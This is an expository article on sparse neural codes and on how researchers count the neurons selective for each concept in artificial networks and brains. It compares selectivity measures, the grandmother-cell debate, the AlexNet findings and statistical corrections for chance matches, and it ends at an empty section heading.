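# Sparse neural codes and how many neurons a network devotes to each concept

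## What a sparse code is and what is being counted

A sparse code represents each thing by activating only a small share of the available neurons. The idea developed in neuroscience and also applies to artificial neural networks. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) treats sparsity as a connection between the two. A network could represent the concept "dog" with one neuron, with a small group, or with a pattern across most of a layer. Counting the neurons that respond to dogs would help show which of these a given network does, but the count is hard to make, partly because "sparsity" refers to several different quantities.

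In an artificial network, a neuron (or unit) multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side, and their activations form the input of the next layer. The weights are set by training, and nobody assigns a concept such as "dog" to a particular neuron. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a filter slides across the picture and produces an activation at every position, but it counts as one neuron. In a brain, the closest equivalent of an activation is the rate at which a cell fires electrical impulses.

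For counting purposes, a concept is any property that inputs can have or lack and that someone can label, such as "contains a dog", "written in French" or "shows this particular person". A neuron is selective for a concept if its activation separates inputs with the concept from those without it, by some stated measure and threshold.

### Three codes on one grid

Take a layer of eight neurons and a list of four concepts, and write a 1 wherever a neuron is selective for a concept. In a local code, each neuron stands for exactly one concept:

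| Local code | dog | wolf | car | boat | Concepts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | | | | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | | | | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | | 1 | | | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | | 1 | | | 1 |
| Neuron 5 | | | 1 | | 1 |
| Neuron 6 | | | 1 | | 1 |
| Neuron 7 | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 8 | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons per concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Total 8 |

In a dense code, a large share of the neurons takes part in representing every concept:

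| Dense code | dog | wolf | car | boat | Concepts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | | | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | | | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | | 1 | | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | | | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 5 | | 1 | 1 | | 2 |
| Neuron 6 | | 1 | | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 7 | | | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 8 | | | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neurons per concept | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Total 16 |

In a sparse code, each concept activates a small share of the neurons, and neurons may serve several concepts:

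| Sparse code | dog | wolf | car | boat | Concepts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | | | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | | | | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | | 1 | | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | | | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 5 | | | 1 | | 1 |
| Neuron 6 | | | | | 0 |
| Neuron 7 | | | | | 0 |
| Neuron 8 | | | | | 0 |
| Neurons per concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Total 8 |

(Two out of eight is not much of a "small share". The grid is too small to look properly sparse.)

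*Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares a local code to a computer keyboard, which has one key per letter. It compares a dense code to the binary patterns that computers use for the same letters, in which about half of the digits are on at any time. Half is the natural upper limit on the average fraction of active neurons, because if more than half are active, one can swap "active" and "inactive" throughout without losing information (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*).

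Definitions of a local code differ in how many neurons can represent each item. Földiák's 2002 chapter allows only one active neuron per state. Foldiak and Endres allow a small set of neurons per item, as long as no neuron belongs to two sets. The first grid uses this looser definition. Counting neurons per concept can't distinguish the local grid from the sparse grid, because every column total is two in both. Only the row totals, which count concepts per neuron, differ.

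### Two counts, one total

The column totals are the neurons per concept and the row totals are the concepts per neuron. Both add up the same 1s, so they must reach the same grand total. If a layer has $N$ neurons, the list has $C$ concepts, each concept has $n$ neurons on average and each neuron serves $c$ concepts on average, then

$$C \times n = N \times c$$

and dividing by the $N \times C$ cells of the grid gives the share of it that is full, $n/N = c/C$.

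In a more realistic example, a layer has 1,000 neurons and the network distinguishes 5,000 concepts, with 20 neurons for each. That fills 100,000 of the grid's 5 million cells, or 2%, and the average neuron is selective for 100 concepts. This code is far from local, even though each concept has only 20 neurons. A local code with 20 neurons per concept could represent only 50 concepts in this layer.

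Suppose an experimenter tests only 50 of the 5,000 concepts, chosen at random. Each still has 20 neurons, so the column totals are correct. But the grid now holds about 1,000 entries, and the average neuron appears to serve one concept instead of 100. Shortening the list of concepts lowers the measured number of concepts per neuron in proportion, without changing the number of neurons counted for each tested concept, so a short list can make almost any code look local.

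An average also hides how much neurons differ. The mean is 100 concepts per neuron if every neuron serves 100, but also if half of the neurons serve 200 and the other half serve none.

### Sparsity of activity

Neuroscientists more often use a grid of neurons and inputs, rather than neurons and concepts, with a 1 wherever an input makes a neuron active. Földiák, for example, draws one with nine cells and seven stimuli. This grid gives two measures of sparsity. Population sparsity is the share of neurons active for one input. Lifetime sparsity, which Földiák calls breadth of tuning, is the share of inputs that activate one neuron. For both measures, a lower number means a sparser code.

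If neurons are simply on or off, the two averages must agree, since each is the number of 1s divided by the number of entries in the table of neurons and inputs. The individual values can still differ. Suppose all the neurons in a layer stay silent for 98 inputs out of 100 and fire together for the other two. Every neuron then has a lifetime sparsity of 2%, which looks selective, but the population sparsity is 0% for 98 inputs and 100% for the other two. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated neurons like these to show that selective neurons do not guarantee a sparse code. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, treat the two notions as interchangeable provided that the stimuli, taken together, activate neurons evenly across the network. This condition makes a single recorded neuron a fair sample of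 the rest, but it does not rule out all of them firing at once.

When activations are graded, as real ones are, even the two averages can differ. They are certain to match only if the measure is a plain average over single activations. A measure that Foldiak and Endres credit to Treves and Rolls is instead a ratio, the square of the mean activation divided by the mean of the squared activations. For a neuron that is either off or on at one fixed strength, this ratio is the share of inputs that switch it on. For exponentially distributed activations, it is 0.5.

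Neither population sparsity nor lifetime sparsity determines the number of neurons per concept. Suppose that every picture activates 20 neurons out of 1,000. Each picture might show one concept that has 20 neurons, or ten concepts that have two neurons each. Population sparsity is 2% either way, but the number of neurons per concept differs by a factor of ten. Földiák similarly observes that a code can be distributed for a busy scene and local for the features in it. Lifetime sparsity is ambiguous too. A neuron is active for 2% of pictures if it is selective for one concept that appears in 2% of them, or for 20 concepts that each appear in 0.1% of them and never appear together. Calculating neurons per concept from activity requires knowing how many concepts an input contains and how often each concept appears. Some neurons may also be active for reasons unrelated to any of the concepts being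 counted, which adds to the activity but not to the count.

### The grandmother cell

The best-known argument about neurons per concept concerns the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to two people who worked independently. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that specialised areas of the cortex contain "gnostic" neurons for things like faces, hands and emotional expressions. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a fictional story about a neurosurgeon who finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she is shown. The surgeon destroys all of these neurons in a patient who is troubled by his mother. Afterwards the patient remembers the food she made but not who cooked it, and the surgeon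 goes on to study grandmother cells.

So the story behind the name has 18,000 cells in it. The phrase nonetheless came to suggest one cell per person, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different claims:

- A neuron responds to only one concept. In the grid, its row total is 1.
- A concept has only one neuron. Its column total is 1.
- One neuron is enough to read off a concept: from that neuron's activation alone, an observer can tell reliably whether the concept is present. Neither total settles this.

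Lettvin's mother cells and the local grid above fit the claim that each neuron responds to only one concept, but they contradict the claim that each concept has only one neuron. Gross's definition of grandmother cells also allows many per grandmother, all with the same response properties, so that losing one or two does no harm.

How well a concept can be read from one neuron is a separate property from both. A neuron that fires for one in ten dog pictures and nothing else responds to a single concept, but it is a poor dog detector because it misses 90% of the dogs. A neuron that fires for every dog and every boat responds to two concepts, but it is a good dog detector in a collection where dogs appear in 5% of the pictures and boats in 0.05%, because about 99% of the pictures it fires for contain a dog.

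The claims also need different evidence. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013), the neuroscientists Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch discuss a neuron in a patient's hippocampus that fired for photographs of Jennifer Aniston. They argue that finding this neuron is strong evidence that others respond to her too, since the chance of finding the only one among billions is minuscule. No experiment could confirm that the neuron responded only to Aniston, because nobody can test every concept. When the patient saw more pictures the next day, it also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Although the headline suggests one cell for one concept, the article argues that a concept has more than one cell and that a cell can respond to more than one concept.

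In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow argued that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. This is a claim about population sparsity, though people easily mistake it for a defence of grandmother cells. According to Gross, Barlow thought that a single cell could not capture the many dimensions of a percept, and proposed that a small number of cells does so together. He called them cardinal cells, because the church has many cardinals but one pope, in answer to the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890.

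Forty years later Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, defended localist representation, which by his definition requires only that a neuron's activity have a meaning on its own, whatever the other neurons are doing. This is close to the claim about reading a concept from one neuron, and Roy is explicit that such neurons can be redundant and can respond to many things. His example is a classic model of reading with separate units for letters and for words, in which the unit for a letter responds to every word that contains it. That unit's row total is 1 on a list of letters and may be in the hundreds on a list of words, although the network is the same. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, complains that recent attempts to revive grandmother cells keep adjusting the definition to fit new observations, and notes that it was never settled whether the term meant *my* grandmother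 or *a* grandmother. Her complaint about the term seems fair, but Roy's property is still real and experimenters can test for it, as long as they don't take a positive result as evidence that the neuron responds to only one concept.

*Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* (2016) raises an objection separate from all of these claims. It argues that such cells lack causal efficacy: they may fire for a concept without contributing to its recognition. Part of the evidence is that the literature reports no patient who lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. An ordinary injury would not destroy only the thousands of neurons for one concept if they were scattered among billions; Lettvin's fictional surgeon had to remove them one by one. The lack of such patients would therefore count against a concept having one neuron or a tight cluster of them, but much less against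 it having thousands of scattered ones.

In artificial networks, a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Neuron 3 in the sparse grid, which responds to wolves and boats, is an example. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space (the space with one axis per neuron) and letting the directions overlap. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer has two neurons and two concepts, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though the directions don't overlap and there are as many neurons as concepts.

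## Deciding when a neuron counts as selective

Each 1 in the grids above depends on a decision about what counts as selective. A real neuron gives a graded response to every picture, and its responses to dogs overlap with its responses to other things, so the number of neurons that count as selective depends heavily on the measure and threshold. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, found 1,403, 6 or 0 selective neurons in one collection of 3,529, depending on the criterion.

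### The measures and what they reward

Most of the measures build on a few simple rates. Set a cutoff on a neuron's activation, and say that the neuron fires for an input if its activation is above the cutoff. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of inputs with the concept for which the neuron fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the concept for which it fires. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are correct, and it also depends on how common the concept is. If recall is $r$, the false-alarm rate is $f$ and a fraction $p$ of all inputs have the concept, then

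$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

so precision is lower for a rare concept than for a common one, even if $r$ and $f$ are the same for both.

The strictest criterion is localist selectivity, which Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues applied to small recurrent networks in 2014. A neuron passes for class $A$ if every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does:

$$\min_{x \in A} a(x) > \max_{x \notin A} a(x)$$

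One blurry dog or one very dog-like wolf is enough to make a neuron fail the test for localist selectivity. Bowers's group also used the gap between the neuron's lowest activation for a dog and its highest for anything else as a score. Recall at fixed precision is a less strict measure. Researchers lower the activation cutoff from the top for as long as precision stays at 100% (or 95%), then record the recall. A recall of 1 at 100% precision is equivalent to localist selectivity.

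In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues judged each neuron by the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They asked people what the images had in common, and called the neuron an "object detector" if more than 75% of them showed the same thing. This method ignores weaker responses, so if a class has 1,200 images, a neuron can get a perfect score while missing 95% of them.

The class-conditional mean index, which Ari Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares averages:

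$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the neuron's mean activation over the class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean over everything else. The index is 0.5 if the class mean is three times the other mean and 0.8 if it is nine times. Only the ratio matters, so a neuron that is nearly always silent can get a high index from very few images. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, constructed extreme cases. A neuron that fires for a single image of the class and for nothing else has an index of 1. A neuron that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every member of one class, has an index of 0.06 even though it separates the class perfectly. The index also assumes that activations are never negative, and it can exceed 1 if $\mu_{\neg A}$ is negative.

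Maximum informedness tries every cutoff and keeps the best value of

$$\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1 = r - f$$

where specificity is the share of non-members that stay below the cutoff, or $1 - f$. It is 1 for perfect separation and close to 0 for a neuron that is no help.

Two other measures also use all the cutoffs, but without choosing one. The area under the ROC curve (a plot of recall against the false-alarm rate) equals the probability that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. Average precision is the mean of precision as the cutoff comes down, weighted by the recall gained at each step:

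$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1}) \times \text{precision}_k$$

### Two neurons worked through

Suppose a data set has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. A patchy neuron has an activation of 10 for a tenth of the images in its class and for 1% of all other images, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for its class and 0.1 for the other images, so its mean index is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. This is high, even though the neuron stays at 0 for 90% of the images in its class.

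A neuron that responds to 80% of the images in its class and 1% of all other images has an informedness of 0.79. But if the class has 1,000 images and there are 999,000 others, the neuron responds to 800 images in its class and 9,990 outside it, so its precision is only about 7%.

| | Patchy neuron, 1,000 classes | Eager neuron, 1,000 classes | Eager neuron, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10% | 80% | 80% |
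| Precision | 1% | 7% | 90% |
| Mean index | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.545 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Average precision | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

In the last column, an experimenter tests the eager neuron on only 10 classes, still with 1,000 images each. The other classes now contain 9,000 images and produce 90 false alarms, so the same neuron's precision rises from 7% to 90%. Unlike the mean index, informedness and the ROC area, precision and average precision depend on how common the concept is.

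I wouldn't call either behaviour a flaw in general. Someone deciding whether to trust the neuron when it fires has to take the concept's frequency into account, but for checking whether the network devotes more neurons to boats than to dogs, a measure that doesn't favour whichever is more common in the photo collection would be better.

### The comparison on AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) made the main comparison of these measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They then measured 233 neurons in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the layer after that (fc7). For the 60-image measure, they used the class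 labels in place of Zhou's human judges.

None of these neurons passed the localist criterion, but the other measures gave very different counts. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons (66%) had a mean index above 0.9, while only 14 (0.6%) had a precision above 0.9. The measures also ranked the neurons differently. Correlations between pairs of four measures ranged from 0.09, for the mean index and recall at 95% precision, to 0.38, for precision and the mean index.

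The mean index also does not identify a single class. Gale and colleagues found in 2019 that the average index in fc7 was 0.848 for a neuron's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. One fc7 neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, at 14%. A count of neurons with an index above 0.8 would include this neuron under both maypoles and chainsaws.

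The neurons that looked most selective did badly as classifiers. One fc6 neuron, number 1199, had a mean index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. But there were 1,241 Monarch images, so a cutoff just below the top 60 gives a recall of 5%. The neuron's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the Monarch images. When the cutoff is set to maximise informedness, which reaches 0.82, Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. They report the same for the neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also preferred Monarchs. For every neuron, at least 96% of the images above the cutoff chosen this way were outside its preferred class. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08.

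Gale and colleagues call these 96% and 99% figures false-alarm rates, but they are one minus precision, the share of a neuron's firings that are wrong. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a neuron with an informedness of 0.91 can have a false-alarm rate of at most 9%, not 99%. Nine percent is about 65,000 images, and with 1,241 Monarchs that makes at most 98% of the firings wrong, so "over 99%" looks slightly too high even as one minus precision. This doesn't affect the argument much.

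Researchers also judge selectivity by eye, using synthetic images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues showed people panels of 100 such images per neuron and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the output neurons, but for fewer than 5% of the neurons in conv5 and fc6. When viewers did agree on an object for an fc6 neuron, it matched the class with the highest mean index only 19% of the time, so an image that looks like a lighthouse is not good evidence that the neuron is selective for lighthouses.

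### Detectors and evidence

Gale and colleagues conclude that these layers contain no object detectors. With a high cutoff, even the best neurons miss most of the class, and with a low one, nearly everything they fire for is outside it. They accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that some cutoff should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that recall and precision are both above 50%. They reported recall at 95% and 100% precision, and precision at the cutoff with the best informedness, but not recall at 50% precision, which would test this standard directly.

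They also argue that a detector should do better than 8% recall at perfect precision. Their own earlier results make this a poor test. AlexNet's output layer has one neuron trained to stand for each class, but in 2019 Gale and colleagues found that these neurons averaged only about 5% on the same measure, before the final step that turns their activations into probabilities. The goldfinch neuron, one of the best, reached 8.4%, about the same as the best hidden neuron.

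This is because AlexNet classifies an image by comparing its output neurons' responses to that image. The goldfinch neuron only has to respond more strongly than the other 999 to pictures of goldfinches. It can respond more strongly to another bird than to a dull goldfinch without causing an error, as long as the other bird's own neuron responds even more strongly. The selectivity measures instead compare one neuron's responses across many images, which the network never does.

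Nearly all goldfinch images activate the goldfinch neuron more than most other images do. The Monarch neuron in fc6 has a weaker form of this property. Its informedness is 0.82, so some cutoff must have at least 82% of the Monarch images above it and at least 82% of the other images below it. Its precision is low, but high precision is hard to achieve for a class that makes up 0.17% of the images.

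A neuron can provide useful evidence for a concept even if it can't classify it alone. When the eager neuron fires, the odds that the image belongs to its class go up by a factor of $r/f = 80$, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 7%. If a second neuron with the same rates and independent errors also fires, the probability rises to about 86%, and a third such neuron raises it above 99%. The next layer could then identify the class reliably from neurons that are each wrong 93% of the times they fire. Real neurons in a layer probably share many of their errors, so combining them would still help, but less than in this example.

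Gale and colleagues also examined supposed bus detectors in two other image networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Zhou's group had identified these neurons by how well their activity overlaps with labelled regions of images. Of the 100 images that activated one of these neurons most strongly, 45 showed buses. That fails the 75% criterion, but only 0.3% of the test images showed buses, so they were 150 times as common among the neuron's top images as expected by chance.

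The paper similarly concedes that the butterfly neuron responds to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes, which would also explain the mixture of hits and misses. Martin gives the example of a neuron that fires whenever a pet's collar is visible. If it is tested only on the classes "cat", "dog" and "mouse", it looks like a mediocre detector of cats and dogs, though it may detect collars perfectly.

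I think Gale and colleagues are right that almost none of these neurons could serve as a classifier, but the number that help to represent a class could be far larger.

### How far the count can move

Martin trained small networks on three data sets: measurements of iris flowers from three species, handwritten digits (MNIST), and pictures of ten kinds of clothing (Fashion). He kept 78 networks that had learned their task, with 9,547 neurons between them, and applied three criteria from the literature or close to it:

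| Data set | Neurons | Precision above 0.75 | Perfect separation of one class | Perfect separation with a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4,194 | 4,048 | 2,800 | 99 |
| MNIST | 3,529 | 1,403 | 6 | 0 |
| Fashion | 1,824 | 590 | 6 | 0 |

The iris figures are high partly because there are only three classes, so even an unselective neuron has a precision of about 0.33.

Martin's version of precision uses as many top images as the class has members, instead of 60, so it no longer judges a large class from a tiny sample. But if fewer images than that activate the neuron, it uses only those that do. One MNIST neuron fired for a single image and scored a perfect 1 on both precision and the mean index, although its informedness was below 0.001. A fifth of the neurons had zero activation for more than 90% of inputs, so some of the 1,403 may hardly ever fire.

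The measure can change a scientific conclusion too. By informedness, selectivity fell as networks grew, from an average of 0.90 with 20 neurons to 0.72 with 400. By precision and the mean index, size made no significant difference. (Even the drop in informedness may be misleading. All of the iris networks learned their task, but many of the small networks for the harder data sets failed and Martin left them out, so the easy data set makes up more of the small-network average.)

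Martin judged maximum informedness the most reliable of his four measures because silent neurons do not inflate it. He preferred it to the ROC area, which he found unreliable when class sizes are unequal, and noted that average precision behaved much like maximum informedness. We would expect the two to agree with three or ten classes, but with a thousand they can differ greatly, as the eager neuron shows.

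### Broad concepts and narrow ones

A more recent comparison reaches a different verdict on some of these measures. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for how well a concept describes a neuron. Their motivating example is a neuron that fires for pets, on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives its scores for four concepts, along with F1, which is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

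| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A count based on precision alone would include this neuron under "pet" and "animal", and one based on recall alone would include it under "dog", "cat" and "pet". A count based on F1 would include it only under "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 metrics through two tests. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, to imitate a concept that is too narrow, and the other adds extra labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve (which is close to average precision), and intersection over union. The area under the ROC curve failed, as did the difference in mean activation and scores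 based only on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.

Maximum informedness has the same weakness as the ROC area when the concept is rare. If we delete half of the concept's labels, the eager neuron's recall is still 80%. The 400 firings that lost their labels now count as false alarms, but they are so few among the 999,500 unlabeled images that informedness stays at 0.79. Precision, however, halves from 7.4% to 3.7%.

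The choice of selectivity measure affects the count because real concepts are nested. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, roughly as in ImageNet, and that a neuron fires for every dog and nothing else. For poodles its recall is 1 and its false-alarm rate is 119/999, so its informedness is 0.88. It scores the same for each of the other 119 breeds. A count with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore assign this neuron, and every other general dog neuron in the layer, to all 120 breeds. F1 would exclude the neuron because its precision for poodles is below 1%. Informedness would also exclude it if poodles were compared only with other dogs, because its score would then drop to 0.

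### Ranks and directions

Some recent studies select neurons by rank, which can't produce a count of selective neurons. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looks for neurons linked to particular emotions in a model that handles images and text. It ranks the neurons by four selectors, merges the rankings, and keeps a fixed number of top-ranking neurons for each emotion. That is reasonable for choosing which neurons to manipulate, but the number of neurons per emotion is an input to the method. One selector is the standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the activations instead of by the sum of the means. For the patchy neuron, d is about 0.4 if the two groups have equal weight, which makes the neuron look much less selective than a mean index of 0.82 does.

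Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) use a measure with the same problem, though it is less obvious. They apply it to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each concept, they rank the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the concept is present. A neuron's surprisal is then the negative logarithm of the share of neurons whose mutual information is at least as high. Apart from ties, a given surprisal cutoff must therefore select the same number of neurons for every concept, even one the network doesn't represent.

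To measure exclusivity, Knauer and Rodner divide a neuron's surprisal for one concept by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts on the list. The highest value was 0.73, for a neuron paired with a diagnostic code for congenital malformations. They conclude that they found no grandmother cells. They also note that a shorter list of concepts tends to raise the score, much as it makes a code look more local in the grid.

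An experimenter must also decide whether a neuron counts as selective if it responds *less* to the concept than to other inputs. Martin found a neuron in a network trained on pictures of clothing that was silent for every picture of one class and fully active for all the others. Its maximum informedness is 0.13 if only higher activation counts, and 1 if lower activation counts too. Including such neurons raised the average informedness in his networks by just 0.02.

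*INTENSE* (2026) compares two methods for identifying selective neurons, using 30,105 neuron-sessions (one neuron in one session) recorded from the hippocampus during open-field exploration. One method fits a regression model and the other uses mutual information. The two methods selected largely different neurons for running speed. Of the 72 that only the regression selected, 45 were less active at higher speeds, and the mutual-information method excludes such neurons by design. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods' different definitions of selectivity, and both may have measured the same responses correctly.

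### Choosing a criterion and showing the curve

The criterion for selectivity should depend on why the neurons are being counted. If the question is whether one neuron is enough to detect a concept, recall and precision both matter, and they should be measured at a stated frequency of the concept. Average precision, or the best F1 over all cutoffs, combines them in one number. It is sensible to test the criterion on the network's output neurons before applying it to hidden ones, because a criterion that rejects neurons trained to represent single classes is too strict to be informative.

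Informedness or the ROC area is more suitable for counting the neurons that carry evidence about a concept, or for comparing a common concept with a rare one. The comparison set should then include close relatives of the concept, as the poodle example shows. A score for a single concept cannot establish whether a neuron serves only that concept, so the experimenter has to test the neuron on the whole list. Precision among the strongest inputs is useful for a first guess at what a neuron responds to. The mean index is hard to recommend for neurons that are often silent.

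Researchers must still choose a threshold for counting a neuron as selective. Bowers's group used the same gap score in three studies but set the threshold for calling a neuron localist at 0.5 in 2014, 0.1 in 2016 and 0.3 in 2017. In the 2016 network, 33 neurons scored above 0.1 and 13 scored above 0.5. Martin saw no sign in his data that detectors formed a separate population from other neurons, which would have made one threshold more natural than another. He therefore prefers to treat selectivity as continuous and report averages.

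But an average over all neurons does not say how many there are for each concept. A better solution is to publish the count as a curve. If $s_i(c)$ is the score of neuron $i$ for concept $c$, then

$$n_c(t) = \text{number of neurons with } s_i(c) > t$$

gives the number of neurons for the concept at every threshold $t$. Where the curve is flat, the count hardly depends on the threshold. Where it is steep, a single figure mostly reflects the experimenter's choice: in Martin's iris networks, raising the threshold on the gap from 0 to 0.5 cuts the count from 2,800 to 99. Curves also show when a comparison has no single answer. If "dog" has 40 neurons with an informedness above 0.5 and two above 0.9, while "boat" has ten and five, then which concept has more neurons depends on the threshold.

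## Correcting a count for chance and for what was not tested

Some neurons pass a selectivity threshold by chance. Suppose an experimenter tests 10,000 neurons on 1,000 concepts and counts a neuron as selective for a concept if its p-value is below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the neuron's activation is unrelated to the concept. These ten million tests would produce about 10,000 matches by chance, an average of ten neurons per concept, even if the network represented none of the concepts. Each neuron would match one concept on average, and about 63% of neurons would match at least one, so noise would look much like a sparse code.

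A count can also be wrong because of what the experimenter left out. A neuron that responds only to lighthouses looks unresponsive in an experiment without lighthouses. Researchers can measure chance matches directly, but they have to infer missing concepts and missing neurons. Those who record from human brains worked out much of the method, because they can reach very few neurons and have about half an hour to test them.

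### Controlling chance matches

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false match among 10 million tests at 5%, the threshold becomes 0.000000005. Almost every match that passes is real, but moderately selective neurons fail, so the count is too low.

False-discovery control limits the share of matches that are false. If $m$ is the number of tests and $R(t)$ is the number of neuron-concept pairs with a p-value of at most $t$, then chance produces about $mt$ of those pairs. The false share is roughly

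$$\frac{mt}{R(t)}$$

and the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses the largest $t$ that keeps this ratio within a chosen limit, such as 5%.

The limit applies to the whole grid, not to each concept. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 concepts have 20 truly matching neurons each and the other 500 have none. If all 10,000 real matches have tiny p-values, a 5% limit gives a threshold of about 0.00005 and admits about 530 false matches, or roughly one for every two concepts. An extra match hardly changes the count for a concept with 20 real ones, but about 200 of the 500 concepts with none will appear to have at least one.

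A neuron can have a low p-value without being very selective. With 1,000 dog images and 999,000 others, an area under the ROC curve of 0.53 is enough to reach p < 0.001, although such a neuron barely separates dogs from anything else. A count therefore requires both a threshold on the selectivity score and an estimate of how many neurons reach that threshold by chance.

The number of neurons that pass by chance depends on how many examples the concept has. Among 10,000 neurons unrelated to a concept, roughly 30 will reach a ROC area of 0.75 if the concept has only ten images, and practically none will if it has 1,000. A fixed threshold can therefore make rare concepts seem to have more neurons than common ones. To compare them fairly, the experimenter should use the same number of images for each concept or estimate the chance count separately for each.

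Shuffling the labels gives an estimate of how many neurons would pass by chance. The experimenter randomly reassigns the "dog" labels among the images and repeats the whole count, including any search for the best cutoff, many times. If 30 neurons pass with the real labels and an average of ten pass with shuffled ones, then about 20 of the 30 are probably real, though this method can't identify which. Using the same shuffled labels for every neuron preserves the correlations between neurons, which a formula for independent tests ignores. If the images come in related groups, such as frames from one film, the labels have to be shuffled by whole groups, because shuffling them image by image would underestimate how many neurons can pass by chance.

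In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) compared their counts with chance using both a formula and shuffling, and got different answers. They recorded 3,681 units from 13 patients who had to remember where pictures appeared in a 3 × 3 grid. (In brain recordings, a "unit" is one neuron, or a few whose signals can't be separated.) They looked for units that responded to particular squares at p < 0.001. A binomial test, which assumed that 0.1% of units would pass by chance, gave p-values below $10^{-23}$ for the counts in the amygdala, the hippocampus and the parahippocampal cortex. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times instead, only the parahippocampal count was significantly above chance, with a p-value of 0.0027, compared with 0.23 in the amygdala and 0.81 in the hippocampus. The results probably differed because each unit could pass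 for any of nine squares and in several time windows, so its chance of passing at least once was well above 0.1%.

Held-out data corrects a different error. When an experimenter picks a neuron for its high score, part of that score is usually due to chance, so the neuron tends to score lower on new inputs. The solution is to choose neurons with one set of inputs and measure them with another. In the opening example, each chance match has a 0.1% probability of passing a second time, so about ten of the 10,000 remain. But if a neuron that is truly selective has an 80% probability of passing each test, requiring two passes also excludes 36% of such neurons.

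These controls correct only for chance, so a neuron that responds to pet collars will pass all of them and be counted as a dog neuron.

### How experimenters find concept cells

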